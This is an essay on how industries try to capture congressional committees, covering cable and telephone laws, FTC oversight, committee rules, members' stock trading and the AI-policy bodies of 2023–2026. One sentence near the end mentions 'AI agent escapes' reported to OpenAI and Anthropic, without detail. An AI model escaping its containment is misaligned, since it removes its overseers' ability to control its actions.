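In 1984 Congress freed cable companies from most price controls, expecting them to face competition. In most towns they faced none, and many customers' bills rose quickly. Firms that wanted to deliver television by satellite or microwave struggled to buy the rights to carry popular channels, many of which cable companies partly owned.

These newcomers found the antitrust subcommittees in Congress more receptive than the commerce committees. Allard (1993), in *The 1992 Cable Act*, says the committees with authority over communications had been "influenced substantially" by established industries, including cable. He credits antitrust inquiries in 1987 and 1988 with prodding those committees to act. Allard lobbied for the microwave firms, so he had reason to describe the committees this way. But his account matches what Baumgartner and Jones found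 for nuclear power, where rival committees took up an issue the main committee had neglected.

Once a cable bill was moving through Congress, other industries tried to add to it. Cable systems had long carried local television stations without paying them, and broadcasters wanted the right to charge. CBS's chief executive estimated that this would bring local stations $300 million to $1 billion a year. Hollywood studios, which made most of the programs, wanted Congress to repeal a license that let cable systems retransmit shows for a small fee. The Los Angeles Times' *Whose Cable Bill Is This, Anyway?* (1992) reports that the studios' lobbyist, Jack Valenti, threatened to support a presidential veto if he didn't get the repeal. The broadcasters warned that they might retaliate by opposing the studios on the issue of sex and violence in television programs.

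The House Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright, insisted on reviewing any bill that contained the broadcasters' provision. Allard thinks this review would probably have killed the bill. Energy and Commerce therefore left the provision out and relied on negotiators to restore it from the Senate version, which they did. House members never voted on the provision separately. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the final bill, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his presidency.

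| Group | What it wanted | What it got in the 1992 Cable Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer groups | Lower cable bills | Price controls on basic cable and, in some cases, on other channels |
| Satellite and microwave firms | Access to popular channels | The right to buy channels linked to cable companies on fair terms |
| Broadcasters | Payment for their signals | A choice between guaranteed free carriage and bargaining for a fee |
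| Hollywood studios | Repeal of the cheap license | Nothing, as the license stayed |
| Cable companies | No new regulation | Defeat on nearly every point |

The cable industry's defeat is good evidence that it had not captured the committees, at least by 1992. Its rivals also did the public some good, because satellite companies profited from competing with cable and so lobbied for a provision that gave customers an alternative.

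The broadcasters' gain is harder to defend. Cable companies warned that they would pass the fees on to subscribers, and the fees have since grown to billions of dollars a year. Consumer groups had accepted the broadcasters' provision to help secure controls on cable prices. In 1996 Congress voted to end most of those controls from 1999 but kept the fees.

### Local against long-distance telephone companies

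A court-ordered breakup split AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984. Seven regional companies, the "Baby Bells", took over local service, and AT&T kept its long-distance business, where it competed with firms such as MCI. Each side wanted to enter the other's market and protect its own. The U.S. Senate's *Communications Act of 1994*, a bill that failed that year, already contained the basic compromise. It would have let the Bells sell long-distance service once the FCC judged that they had opened their local networks to competitors. In 1995 the two sides fought mainly over how strict that test should be.

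The Bell companies and their long-distance rivals were well matched in donations and lobbyists. In the six months before the 1996 law passed, the Bells gave $2.3 million to congressional campaigns and the three largest long-distance companies gave $2.1 million, according to Essential Guide to Telecommunications' *Impact of the Telecommunications Act of 1996*. Representative Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, joked that one side or the other had hired "anybody in this town who has a pulse". The long-distance companies hired Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader, and the Bells hired Ralph Everett, a former chief counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee.

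Some of the lobbying was dishonest. The Los Angeles Times article *Reform Bill Prompts a Frenzy of Lobbying* describes thousands of telegrams that a long-distance coalition sent to lawmakers in the names of individual voters. Many of the supposed senders had never authorized the telegrams, and at least one had been dead for months.

The Bells and the long-distance companies also looked for support outside the committees. Thomas Bliley, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House committee, had a large AT&T plant in his district, and the long-distance companies relied heavily on him. But Speaker Newt Gingrich took control of the House bill, and for months the Bells did better. The long-distance companies then turned to the White House, and President Clinton wrote to the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee attacking important parts of the bill. A firm that loses in committee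 has a better chance of reversing the result if it can also afford to lobby the president.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave something to nearly every industry involved. The Bells could offer long-distance service after meeting the FCC's test. Their competitors could lease the Bells' local lines at prices based on cost. Cable companies got relief from price controls and could offer telephone service. Broadcasters could own more stations. Only existing stations could apply at first for new digital channels, which the FCC then gave them for free.

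Larry Pressler, the Senate committee's chairman, said in a 1995 floor debate that the committee had approved its version 17–2. The final law passed 91–5 in the Senate and 414–16 in the House. These majorities are surprising after such a bitter fight. Many members sincerely believed that competition would lower prices, but a bargain in which each industry gave up some protection in return for a new market would also explain the votes. Some of the concessions came at the expense of television viewers, who had no comparable lobby. They lost price controls on most cable channels, and taxpayers received nothing for the digital channels.

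The promised competition developed slowly. The FCC did not allow a Bell company to offer long-distance service until December 1999, in New York. Senator John McCain had voted against the 1996 act, and in early 2003, when he was about to chair the Commerce Committee again, he blamed it for massive litigation and thousands of new regulations, according to eWeek's *Lawmakers denounce 1996 telecom act as severely flawed*. McCain was the second-largest recipient of the industry's campaign money between 1998 and 2004, with $475,000, by a Center for Public Integrity count. His 2000 presidential run probably accounts for some of that money.

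The Bells kept trying to loosen the terms. In 2002 the House passed a bill that would have let them sell long-distance high-speed data services without first opening their local networks. Its sponsors, Billy Tauzin and John Dingell, led their parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Bells had won over that committee's leaders, but they also needed the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ernest Hollings, called the bill "blasphemy", as eWeek's *Bells Win Round 1* recounts, and it died in the Senate.

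The rivalry didn't last, because the Bells bought two of the largest long-distance companies. In 2005 SBC, one of the Bells, bought AT&T and took its name, and Verizon, which grew out of two others, bought MCI soon afterwards. The long-distance companies had been the Bells' best-funded opponents in Congress.

### When the firms agree

Rival firms can help a committee because they have reason to expose each other's misleading claims, and because each gives members a wealthy ally when they want to refuse the other. But firms that disagree about who may enter a market often agree about how much they should have to do for their customers.

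In 2017 Congress repealed broadband privacy rules that the large cable and telephone companies, rivals for decades, had all opposed. The FCC had voted in October 2016 to require internet providers to get customers' permission before using or selling sensitive information, such as their browsing history. Advertisers also opposed the rules. Google and Facebook competed with the large internet providers for advertising money, but had little reason to defend strict privacy rules that Congress might later apply to websites. A few small internet providers objected to the repeal, but they had far less money than AT&T had spent against the Bells.

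Congress repealed the FCC's broadband privacy rules in March 2017 under a law that lets simple majorities cancel recent regulations. The Senate voted 50–48 and the House 215–205, with no Democratic votes in favor. Marsha Blackburn, who chaired the House communications subcommittee, sponsored the House version, but the repeal reached both floors without a committee markup. The repeal also barred the FCC from issuing substantially the same rules again.

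The repeal looks more like corrosive capture than either of the 1990s laws, because the industry sought it and customers lost a protection they were about to receive. Supporters did have a reasonable argument, since the rules would have held internet providers to a stricter standard than websites that collect similar data. Republicans also generally disliked the Obama-era FCC's regulations, so many would probably have voted for repeal without any lobbying. The party-line vote makes the industry's contribution hard to measure, but no large company pushed to keep the rules.

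### Steering a regulator

The commerce committees affect companies even when they pass no laws, because they can influence the agencies they oversee. In the 1970s the FTC pursued oil companies, cereal makers, funeral homes and advertisers who targeted children. By 1979 many people in Congress and the press called it a runaway agency. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested that view against the theory that the agency had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted.

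Critics pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on the FTC. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a magazine version of their study, Weingast and Moran reply that hearings would also be rare if Congress controlled the agency successfully. Committees can influence an agency's budget and appointments, and their staff talk to officials regularly. An agency that knows this will avoid angering its committee, so the committee rarely needs to punish it with a hearing.

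Ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, served as the measure of senators' views and predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. From 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

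After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Congress then halted the FTC's rules on children's advertising and several of its investigations. Weingast and Moran conclude that the agency's overseers had changed and that it had too many cases under way to change direction quickly, not that it had escaped congressional control.

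The study's evidence has weaknesses. Its statistics cover only 13 years, and other things changed in the same period. In letters to the magazine Regulation, Paul Chassy, a law scholar, argued that Robinson-Patman cases fell because an FTC chairman who had favored them left. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that the study ignored the House. He added that business lobbying had grown more sophisticated and the public more skeptical of regulation just as the subcommittee changed.

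In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe made the broader criticism that the theory of congressional dominance explained why legislators would want to control agencies but not how they did it, and that it neglected the president, the courts and the agency's own aims. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* likewise faults the theory for ignoring the president's power as party leader. These objections make it doubtful that one subcommittee directed the FTC, but they don't rule out that it had some influence. Katzmann himself wrote that the agency mostly stayed within what it saw as the will of Congress.

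For a decade this subcommittee pushed the FTC to be tougher on business, so this isn't a case of capture. But it shows why companies would try to influence a committee, since a friendlier one might lead to fewer investigations without a vote in Congress.

De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, looked for this kind of influence in state telephone regulation. Under the 1996 act, state commissions set the prices that new competitors paid to lease the Bells' local lines. The Bells wanted high prices and their competitors wanted low ones. The act required commissions to base prices on cost, but at the end of 2002 leasing a line cost $7.70 a month in Manhattan and $12.14 in Houston.

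De Figueiredo and Edwards' 2005 draft uses more than 53,000 campaign contributions, worth over $22 million, from telecoms interests to state legislative candidates. When the newcomers' share of this money rose by 10 percentage points, the price of a line in a state's densest areas fell by about 4%. The commissions set the prices, but the legislators who received the money could influence the commissions through budgets, appointments and oversight. Money given to candidates for governor made no clear difference, although the data on it were thinner.

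The result appeared only when the researchers compared each state with itself over time, not when they compared states with each other. The main worry is that a hidden factor, such as a shift in a state's politics, both lowered prices and encouraged newcomers to give. The researchers calculated that such factors would have to be more than five times as important as the ones they measured to explain away the result. Their other check is less convincing because they built it from the contributions themselves, so it could have the same bias. They also counted contributions to legislators in general, so the result doesn't show whether committee members were the ones who mattered.

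If the estimate is right, money affected the lease price even though rival firms gave on both sides, and the price moved in favor of the side that gave relatively more. It is less clear whether the public lost, since cheaper leases helped competitors reach city customers but reduced the profits that the Bells used to subsidize service elsewhere.

Companies may now gain less from a committee's influence over the FTC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can fire the agency's commissioners without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A company that wants the FTC to drop a case now has more reason to lobby the White House. In August, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the ruling, argued that Congress still has powers it underuses, according to the American Antitrust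 Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Congress controls the agency's funding, and the Senate must confirm its commissioners.

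## Which committee rules make capture harder?

In the fights over cable and local telephone lines, companies often won or lost because a second committee had a say. Each chamber of Congress mostly decides how many committees share a subject, how long members may stay on a committee, and much of what members and witnesses must disclose. Rules that keep an industry at a distance nearly always have a drawback, most often a loss of expertise.

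### Dividing a subject among several committees

In theory, divided oversight might be harder to corrupt. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) modeled self-interested regulators who can make private deals with the firm they regulate. If only one official in government knows that a firm could afford to charge much less, she can offer to keep quiet in return for a favor. When two officials each know part of the firm's finances, neither can promise full secrecy, so each has less to offer. Laffont and Martimort found that splitting up tasks and information can reduce regulators' room for wasteful deals, and that competition between regulators can leave the public better off.

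Committees differ from regulators because much of their power is over bills, and a bill can die in any committee that has to approve it. Suppose each committee has a 30% chance of siding with a company, and committees decide independently. Requiring approval from three committees instead of one raises the company's chance of blocking a bill from 30% to about 66%, but lowers its chance of getting a bill it wants through committee from 30% to about 3%.

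| What the company wants | Chance with one committee | Chance with three |
|---|---|---|
| A favor that every committee must approve | 30% | 3% |
| No investigation by any committee | 30% | 3% |
| The defeat of a bill that any one committee can stop | 30% | 66% |

One party usually chairs every committee in a chamber, so real committees aren't independent, and the true figures for three committees would be closer to 30%. The Speaker of the House can also choose a lead committee for a bill and set deadlines for the others, which weakens a reluctant committee's power to delay. But the last row matters for industries that have few rules to repeal and mainly want to prevent new ones. They may benefit when several committees share power over a bill, but not when several committees can investigate them. Congress already divides hearings among committees more freely than it divides bills, which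 is how other committees could examine nuclear power while one committee still controlled the legislation.

Overlapping committees might also give a chamber better information. Krishna showed that, in theory, members with opposing biases can together reveal everything the chamber needs to know, because a false report from one will conflict with an honest report from the other. Krehbiel (2001) doubted this because he thought the signaling it required was less plausible than in earlier models. Researchers had also found that chambers restrict amendments more when a committee's members disagree, though Krishna's theory implies that chambers need such limits least for those committees.

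The theory concerns members of a single committee, but two committees with different supporters could check each other in a similar way. For example, anyone comparing the Agriculture and Financial Services committees' votes on the swaps bill that Citigroup helped write could have seen that Financial Services was unusually friendly to the banks.

#### When a second committee is an escape route

An agency that dislikes one committee's decision can sometimes appeal to another. Congress's intelligence committees approve programs, but the appropriations committees provide the money. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, disclosed that his committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to kill a satellite program. The appropriations committees funded it anyway. The New York Times reported that the program's cost had grown from $5 billion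 to $9.5 billion and that it could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather.

This happened often, according to Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff. The appropriators had little time to examine requests. In fiscal 2010, each member of the Senate subcommittee that handled defense and intelligence was responsible for $33.5 billion of spending, about three times as much as each member of the next busiest subcommittee. Secrecy made the problem worse, because the intelligence committees could rarely complain in public. Senators voted 73–24 against letting the intelligence committees control the money too, and all but one member of the Appropriations Committee opposed the change.

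Armed Services, Judiciary, Homeland Security and other committees also handle some intelligence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* reports that some critics blame this overlap for the intelligence committees' limited authority and expertise, while others think it makes more members aware of what the agencies are doing.

#### Does Congress lose control when more committees are involved?

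For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed federal executives about 2007 and 2008. The 2,225 who replied, a third of those approached, came from 128 agencies and bureaus. They rated how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over their agency's policy. They also estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency, most often answering three or four.

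Executives thought the president had more influence relative to Congress when more committees were involved. Going from one or two committees to three or four raised the president's relative influence by 0.22 points on a scale from −4 to +4, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. Clinton and colleagues illustrate the full range of the effect by comparing an agency that no committee oversees with one that nine or more oversee. If the president and Congress both had "a good bit" of influence over the first, the president would have the same influence over the second, but Congress would have only "some". Among executives in the same agency, the effect was about a third as large.

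The pattern remained after Clinton and colleagues adjusted for each agency's ideological leaning and for the possibility that agencies with many committees do more things or matter more to the president. They also found no sign that causation ran the other way, with committees becoming more involved where the White House was gaining influence.

When several committees oversee an agency, their weakness may come from the difficulty of coordinating more than from disagreement. Clinton and colleagues could identify the committees by name for 30 agencies, and executives mentioned an average of 11 per agency. For 25 of the 30, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's staff and at least one was more conservative. Yet the spread of the committees' views made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of committees. They call this analysis speculative.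 A president can act alone, while committees have to agree on a response, and each has some reason to leave the work to the others.

The survey covers one period, when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican president was finishing his second term. It compares the influence of Congress with that of the president and doesn't measure how much companies gained. The closest it comes is a check that replaces Congress's influence with that of interest groups. The results were much the same, so interest groups apparently didn't gain influence relative to the White House at agencies with more committees. That is mildly reassuring about capture, but a company that can't persuade a dozen committees may still be able to persuade the president, as the long-distance telephone companies did in 1995.

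#### Homeland security

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission advised each chamber to assign homeland security to a single permanent committee with nonpartisan staff. Both chambers now have a homeland security committee, but many other committees kept parts of the subject, and 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security by 2010. The commission's leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, told Congress that overlapping jurisdictions had left its oversight unsatisfactory.

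Members of Congress have good reasons to keep oversight of the Department of Homeland Security split among 108 panels. A seat on one of them lets a member ask about security grants, disaster relief or a constituent's visa. Few of these members gain anything by spending their time on the department's overall direction. In the early 1990s, Congress had to use surveys of agency officials and other methods to find out which of its committees oversaw which agencies. The joint committee that did this considered matching committees to departments but decided against it because it thought the executive branch should be reorganized first.

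A contractor could hardly capture 108 panels, but it also has less to fear from overseers who don't coordinate. The department's officials can also spend a lot of time answering similar questions from different people. The case suggests that dividing a subject among more panels stops helping well before 108, though none of this evidence shows whether the best number is two or six.

#### Broad committees and new subjects

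A committee with a narrow subject may be slow to notice a new technology. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) examined 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active on it than narrow ones. The effect varied widely, even within one policy area, and Sheingate concluded that it depends on how well a new issue fits the existing committees. More activity doesn't necessarily mean better oversight, since an active committee may be promoting an industry. Still, a company with a new product is more likely to face questions if several broad committees could plausibly claim jurisdiction over it.

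However a chamber divides jurisdiction among its committees, the division is unlikely to last. King (1994) studied the hearings of the House Commerce Committee from 1947 to 1990 and found that committees gain jurisdiction gradually, as each decision about where to send a bill sets a precedent for the next. The House's formal reforms of 1946, 1974 and 1980 mattered less. Companies can influence these precedents because how a bill is drafted affects which committee receives it.

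### Limiting how long members serve

Most committees in Congress let members stay as long as they like, but the intelligence committees have had term limits. The House committee has limited its members to four terms, or eight years, since its creation in 1977. The Senate committee had an eight-year limit for almost three decades. The usual explanation is that members who stayed too long would grow close to the agencies and stop questioning them.

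The 9/11 Commission thought the loss of expertise was the greater danger and advised Congress to drop the term limits. The Senate did so in 2005. That was one of several commission proposals the Senate committee adopted, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2019). The House kept its limit. A later article by Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain current events, lists that limit among the reasons for weak oversight, since members have to leave just as they have learned the subject.

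Zegart argues against the limits in more detail. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight years. Few members arrive knowing them. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–10 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have served in the military. Zegart also counted how many members stayed on three kinds of committee for at least ten years.

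| Committee | Senate members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | House members |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

These figures overstate the case, because a rule that makes members leave after eight years will obviously reduce the number who stay for ten. She also reports that most members of the House committee stayed four years or less, at most half the time the rule allowed, which suggests that the rule wasn't the main cause of inexperience. Some presumably lost an election or their party's seat on the committee, but many seem to have had little wish to stay.

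Zegart argues that members like term limits on the intelligence committees because the work is secret and does little for their voters, and the limits let them move to a more useful committee without seeming to abandon their duty. The former CIA director Michael Hayden observed that nobody wins "a bridge built or a road paved" for their district through intelligence work. Zegart also points out that Congress has never limited terms on the armed services committees, where members could just as easily grow too close to the Pentagon.

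Her evidence that intelligence oversight is weak is more convincing than her evidence that term limits caused the weakness. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77. The Senate committee considered about six bills a year between 1985 and 2005, compared with 161 for Banking. But the intelligence committees also lacked control over money, and much of their work happens in private briefings. A better test would compare the Senate committee before and after 2005 with the House committee over the same years. It should also check whether senators became more deferential to the agencies as they served longer, which the limits were supposed to prevent.

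The effects of term limits are even harder to predict on a committee that oversees an industry. Few lobbyists work on intelligence, and in 2008 only 4% of the interest groups in a standard directory dealt with foreign policy of any kind. In farming, by contrast, organized growers give Iowa's senators free information and reward them for using it, so the senators become both experts and allies of the growers. A term limit would give them less time to become either.

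Industries would also adapt to constant turnover on committees. Business donors to members of Congress quickly moved their money to whoever took over a committee seat, and donors still gave extra to committee members in states that limit legislators' terms. Lobbyists would always have inexperienced members to brief, and members would depend more on staff, who might outlast them. The clearest gain would be that former members' and aides' contacts on the committee would lose value sooner.

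Term limits for chairs alone would probably sacrifice less expertise than limits for all members, because a former chair could stay on the committee. The evidence on donations also suggests that industries value the chair far more than an ordinary seat. Each new chair might also hold hearings on bills that the previous one had shelved for years.

### Setting up a temporary rival

House leaders have twice responded to a standing committee's handling of climate change by creating a select committee alongside it. In 2007 the Energy and Commerce Committee had jurisdiction over most climate policy. Its chairman, John Dingell, was a Michigan Democrat who had defended the car industry for decades, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming partly to get around him. Dingell objected, and the new committee got no power over bills.

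Dingell's position wasn't necessarily the result of capture. Carmakers employed many of his voters, so he had a reason to protect the industry whether or not it lobbied him. Either way, his position was an obstacle for anyone who wanted a climate bill. Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, found that the select committee and its chairman, Ed Markey, increased the attention Congress gave to energy and the environment despite having no legislative authority. They did it through hearings, as did the committees that broke the nuclear monopoly.

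The House passed a climate bill only after Energy and Commerce changed chairs. In November 2008 House Democrats voted 137–122 to replace Dingell with Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who favored stricter environmental rules. The committee then approved a bill by Waxman and Markey, who was also a member, and the House passed it 219 to 212 the following June. The select committee may have helped by keeping the subject in the news, but replacing Dingell removed the obstacle, and Barack Obama's election had made a climate law look possible. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Republicans closed the select committee when they took over the House in 2011.

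Democrats created the Select Committee on the Climate Crisis after regaining the House, and it ran from 2019 to 2023. Activists had wanted a committee that would draft legislation and exclude any member who had accepted money from fossil fuel companies. Party leaders rejected both demands, and the committee had no subpoena power of its own. In 2020 its Democratic majority published a report with hundreds of recommendations, which standing committees were free to use or ignore. A new Republican majority again let the committee lapse.

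Industries have little reason to court a temporary committee that has no power over bills, and such a committee can give their critics a place to testify. But its records and its staff's experience tend to disperse when it closes. Both climate committees lasted only as long as the majority that created them, so the companies they examined could wait for them to close. Temporary committees therefore seem most useful when a standing committee has neglected an issue and supporters of a new law need to draw attention to it quickly.

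### Disclosure, shares and recusal

House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants, federal contracts, and payments from foreign governments that relate to the subject of the hearing. The witnesses don't have to list their employer's corporate donors. A scholar at a research institute that takes money from banks can therefore testify about banking law without mentioning the money, unless a member asks.

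Knowing about a committee's bias helps legislators allow for it but doesn't give them the facts. In the farm subsidy example based on Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, suppose the chamber wrongly believes that a committee with a bias of 0.1 is neutral. The committee understates farmers' income by 0.1, and the chamber accepts the figure. Nearly every mistake then favors farmers, but the chamber's average squared error is only about 0.009. Once the chamber learns of the bias, it stops trusting exact figures. Its mistakes no longer favor farmers on average, but the error rises to 0.031. In this model, exposing a hidden bias reduces the average error only if the bias is larger than about a third of the range of possible outcomes.

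Disclosure would still be worth having on Carpenter and Moss's view of capture, because the aim is to prevent a consistent tilt toward an industry. But the example shows that disclosure should come with another source of information, such as a witness from the opposite side or an analyst on the committee's own staff, because legislators can't learn what is true just from knowing whom to distrust.

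#### Members' shares

Members of Congress may buy and sell shares in companies they oversee. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that insider trading laws apply to them and requires them to disclose trades within 45 days. The government rarely enforces the act.

On July 22, 2026, the House voted 232–198 for a bill that would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying new shares, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). They could keep shares they already owned and sell them after giving at least seven days' public notice. The fine would be $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was larger, plus any profit. Only 13 Democrats voted for the bill. Many other Democrats thought it too weak, and Republicans had added an unrelated requirement for voters to show photo identification. On September 30 the bill won 53 of the 60 Senate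 votes it needed to advance, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

A stricter bill led by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would ban ownership as well as trading and would cover the president and vice president. A Senate committee approved it in 2025, but it has not reached the floor. In the House, a bipartisan group proposed making members sell their shares within 90 days of taking office. The effort failed when Democratic leaders insisted on including the president.

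Stock trading by members of Congress became an issue again after the midterm elections, in which more than half of voters said government corruption was crucial to their choice. House Republicans dropped a narrow bill in early December when some of their members called it inadequate. They then planned a vote the following week on a version that would also cover the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). The new version would still ban only purchases and require notice of sales. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is expected to become Speaker in January 2027, has promised a comprehensive ban on trading by members.

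The Republican bills would ban members from buying shares but not from owning them. A member who bought bank shares before her election could keep them for twenty years on a banking committee and profit from every law that favored banks. This is a conflict of interest rather than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the banks need not do anything to bring it about. It could still shift a committee's decisions toward an industry. Requiring members to sell their shares would remove the financial stake but not the outlook of someone who had spent a career in banking. It might also discourage some people with business experience from running, as cooling-off rules seem to do with moderates.

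#### Stepping aside

The House tells members not to vote on a question in which they have a direct personal or financial interest, but it lets each member decide whether they have one. By long-standing precedent, an interest shared with a large class of people, such as everyone who owns bank shares, doesn't count. A banking committee member who owns bank shares can therefore vote on nearly any banking bill.

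A stricter recusal rule for committees would often silence the members who know the subject best, because legislators tend to join the committees that oversee their old industries. Their constituents would also lose a vote each time. The rule would miss much of a chair's power unless it covered decisions about which bills get a hearing. Parties could avoid some of these problems by asking members to sell their shares in an industry before giving them a seat on the committee that oversees it. A member who refused could serve on another committee and keep her vote.

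## How do AI companies reach the committees that oversee them now?

No committee in Congress focuses mainly on AI, although members proposed one in late 2026. An AI company therefore deals with different committees depending on what it wants. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a guide for congressional staff that lists 15 committees with some responsibility for AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House.

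### Which committees control what

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing and standards, including CAISI | Commerce | Science |
| Consumer protection and the FTC | Commerce | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls on AI chips | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Copyright and the courts | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Cybersecurity of civilian infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
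| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies' use of AI | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| National laboratories and energy | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce, Science |

The eighth Senate committee on the list, Foreign Relations, has held hearings on AI diplomacy. The guide leaves out the appropriations committees, which decide how much money agencies such as CAISI get.

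A chipmaker that wants to sell more to China needs support on Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, and can mostly ignore the committees that write testing rules. A company that wants Congress to override state AI laws needs support on other committees. But many companies mainly want to avoid new rules, and they have needed little help from any committee to do that. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the 2025–26 Congress by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Even the bills that cleared committee over the summer were still waiting for the House floor in mid-September.

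The committees also differ in how easily they can investigate. The chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee can issue subpoenas without the consent of the senior member of the other party. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce, has sought the same power. Few AI companies would welcome that, but it would also let a chair friendly to the industry decide alone which companies not to investigate.

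### Briefings outside the committees

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to brief the whole chamber at once. He and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young organized nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 150 people took part in the series.

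Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings and publish the material, but he did not. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not check their claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. Senator Josh Hawley stayed away from the first forum for similar reasons. Schumer defended the closed meetings by saying that senators and executives would speak more frankly in private.

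The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. Hickok and Rotenberg object that it had little on safeguards and mentioned data centers once. The emphasis on spending suited the companies, but also universities and senators with research laboratories in their states, so it's weak evidence that the executives in the room shaped the result. Hickok and Rotenberg also think secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because the public never learned why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed the failure on Republicans walking away from negotiations, and both explanations could be right.

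The House used a more conventional method, a bipartisan task force. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. The task force's report that December had more than 250 pages and made 89 recommendations, mostly for gradual changes by existing agencies and committees. The task force had no power over bills and ended with that Congress.

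Democrats then set up their own body, the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries announced on December 9, 2025. It was to meet throughout 2026, with Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) quotes Jeffries' complaint that Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force. According to the announcement, the commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", other interested groups and the relevant committees.

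That phrase drew criticism the same day. Shaw and Moore (2025) reported in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* that Gottheimer held up to tens of millions of dollars of shares in technology companies that were trying to stop states from regulating AI. He had also helped introduce a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Lofgren, an ex officio co-chair, had received more money from the internet industry over her career than all but one other current House Democrat.

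Lofgren has represented part of Silicon Valley since 1995, so her large career total partly reflects where she lives and how long she has served. Gottheimer, who worked for Microsoft before he entered Congress, has said that an outside manager handles his trades. That would address a suspicion of insider trading, but he still has a conflict of interest because he gains if the companies do well. Neither her career total nor his investments show that the commission's advice changed.

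The commission has no formal power, but companies that took part had a year of access to the likely next chairs of the two House committees that matter most to AI developers. Its ex officio co-chairs, Lofgren and Frank Pallone, are the senior Democrats on House Science and on Energy and Commerce, respectively. Both would ordinarily become chairs when Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

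The newest group, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is an informal association of members that George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched on November 19, 2026. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 19 Democrats and seven Republicans as founding members, besides the three co-chairs. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Obernolte, Lofgren, Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee all joined, which means largely the same people have led or joined three of these bodies.

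The caucus plans to endorse bills, inform members' offices and give members outside the relevant committees a part in AI policy. After a serious incident, it would bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members and staff. Its founders cite the AI agent escapes that House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about in August. The promise to include independent experts is important because a caucus can't issue subpoenas, so the company responsible for an incident could decline to come or choose what to tell members.

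### Lobbyists and witnesses

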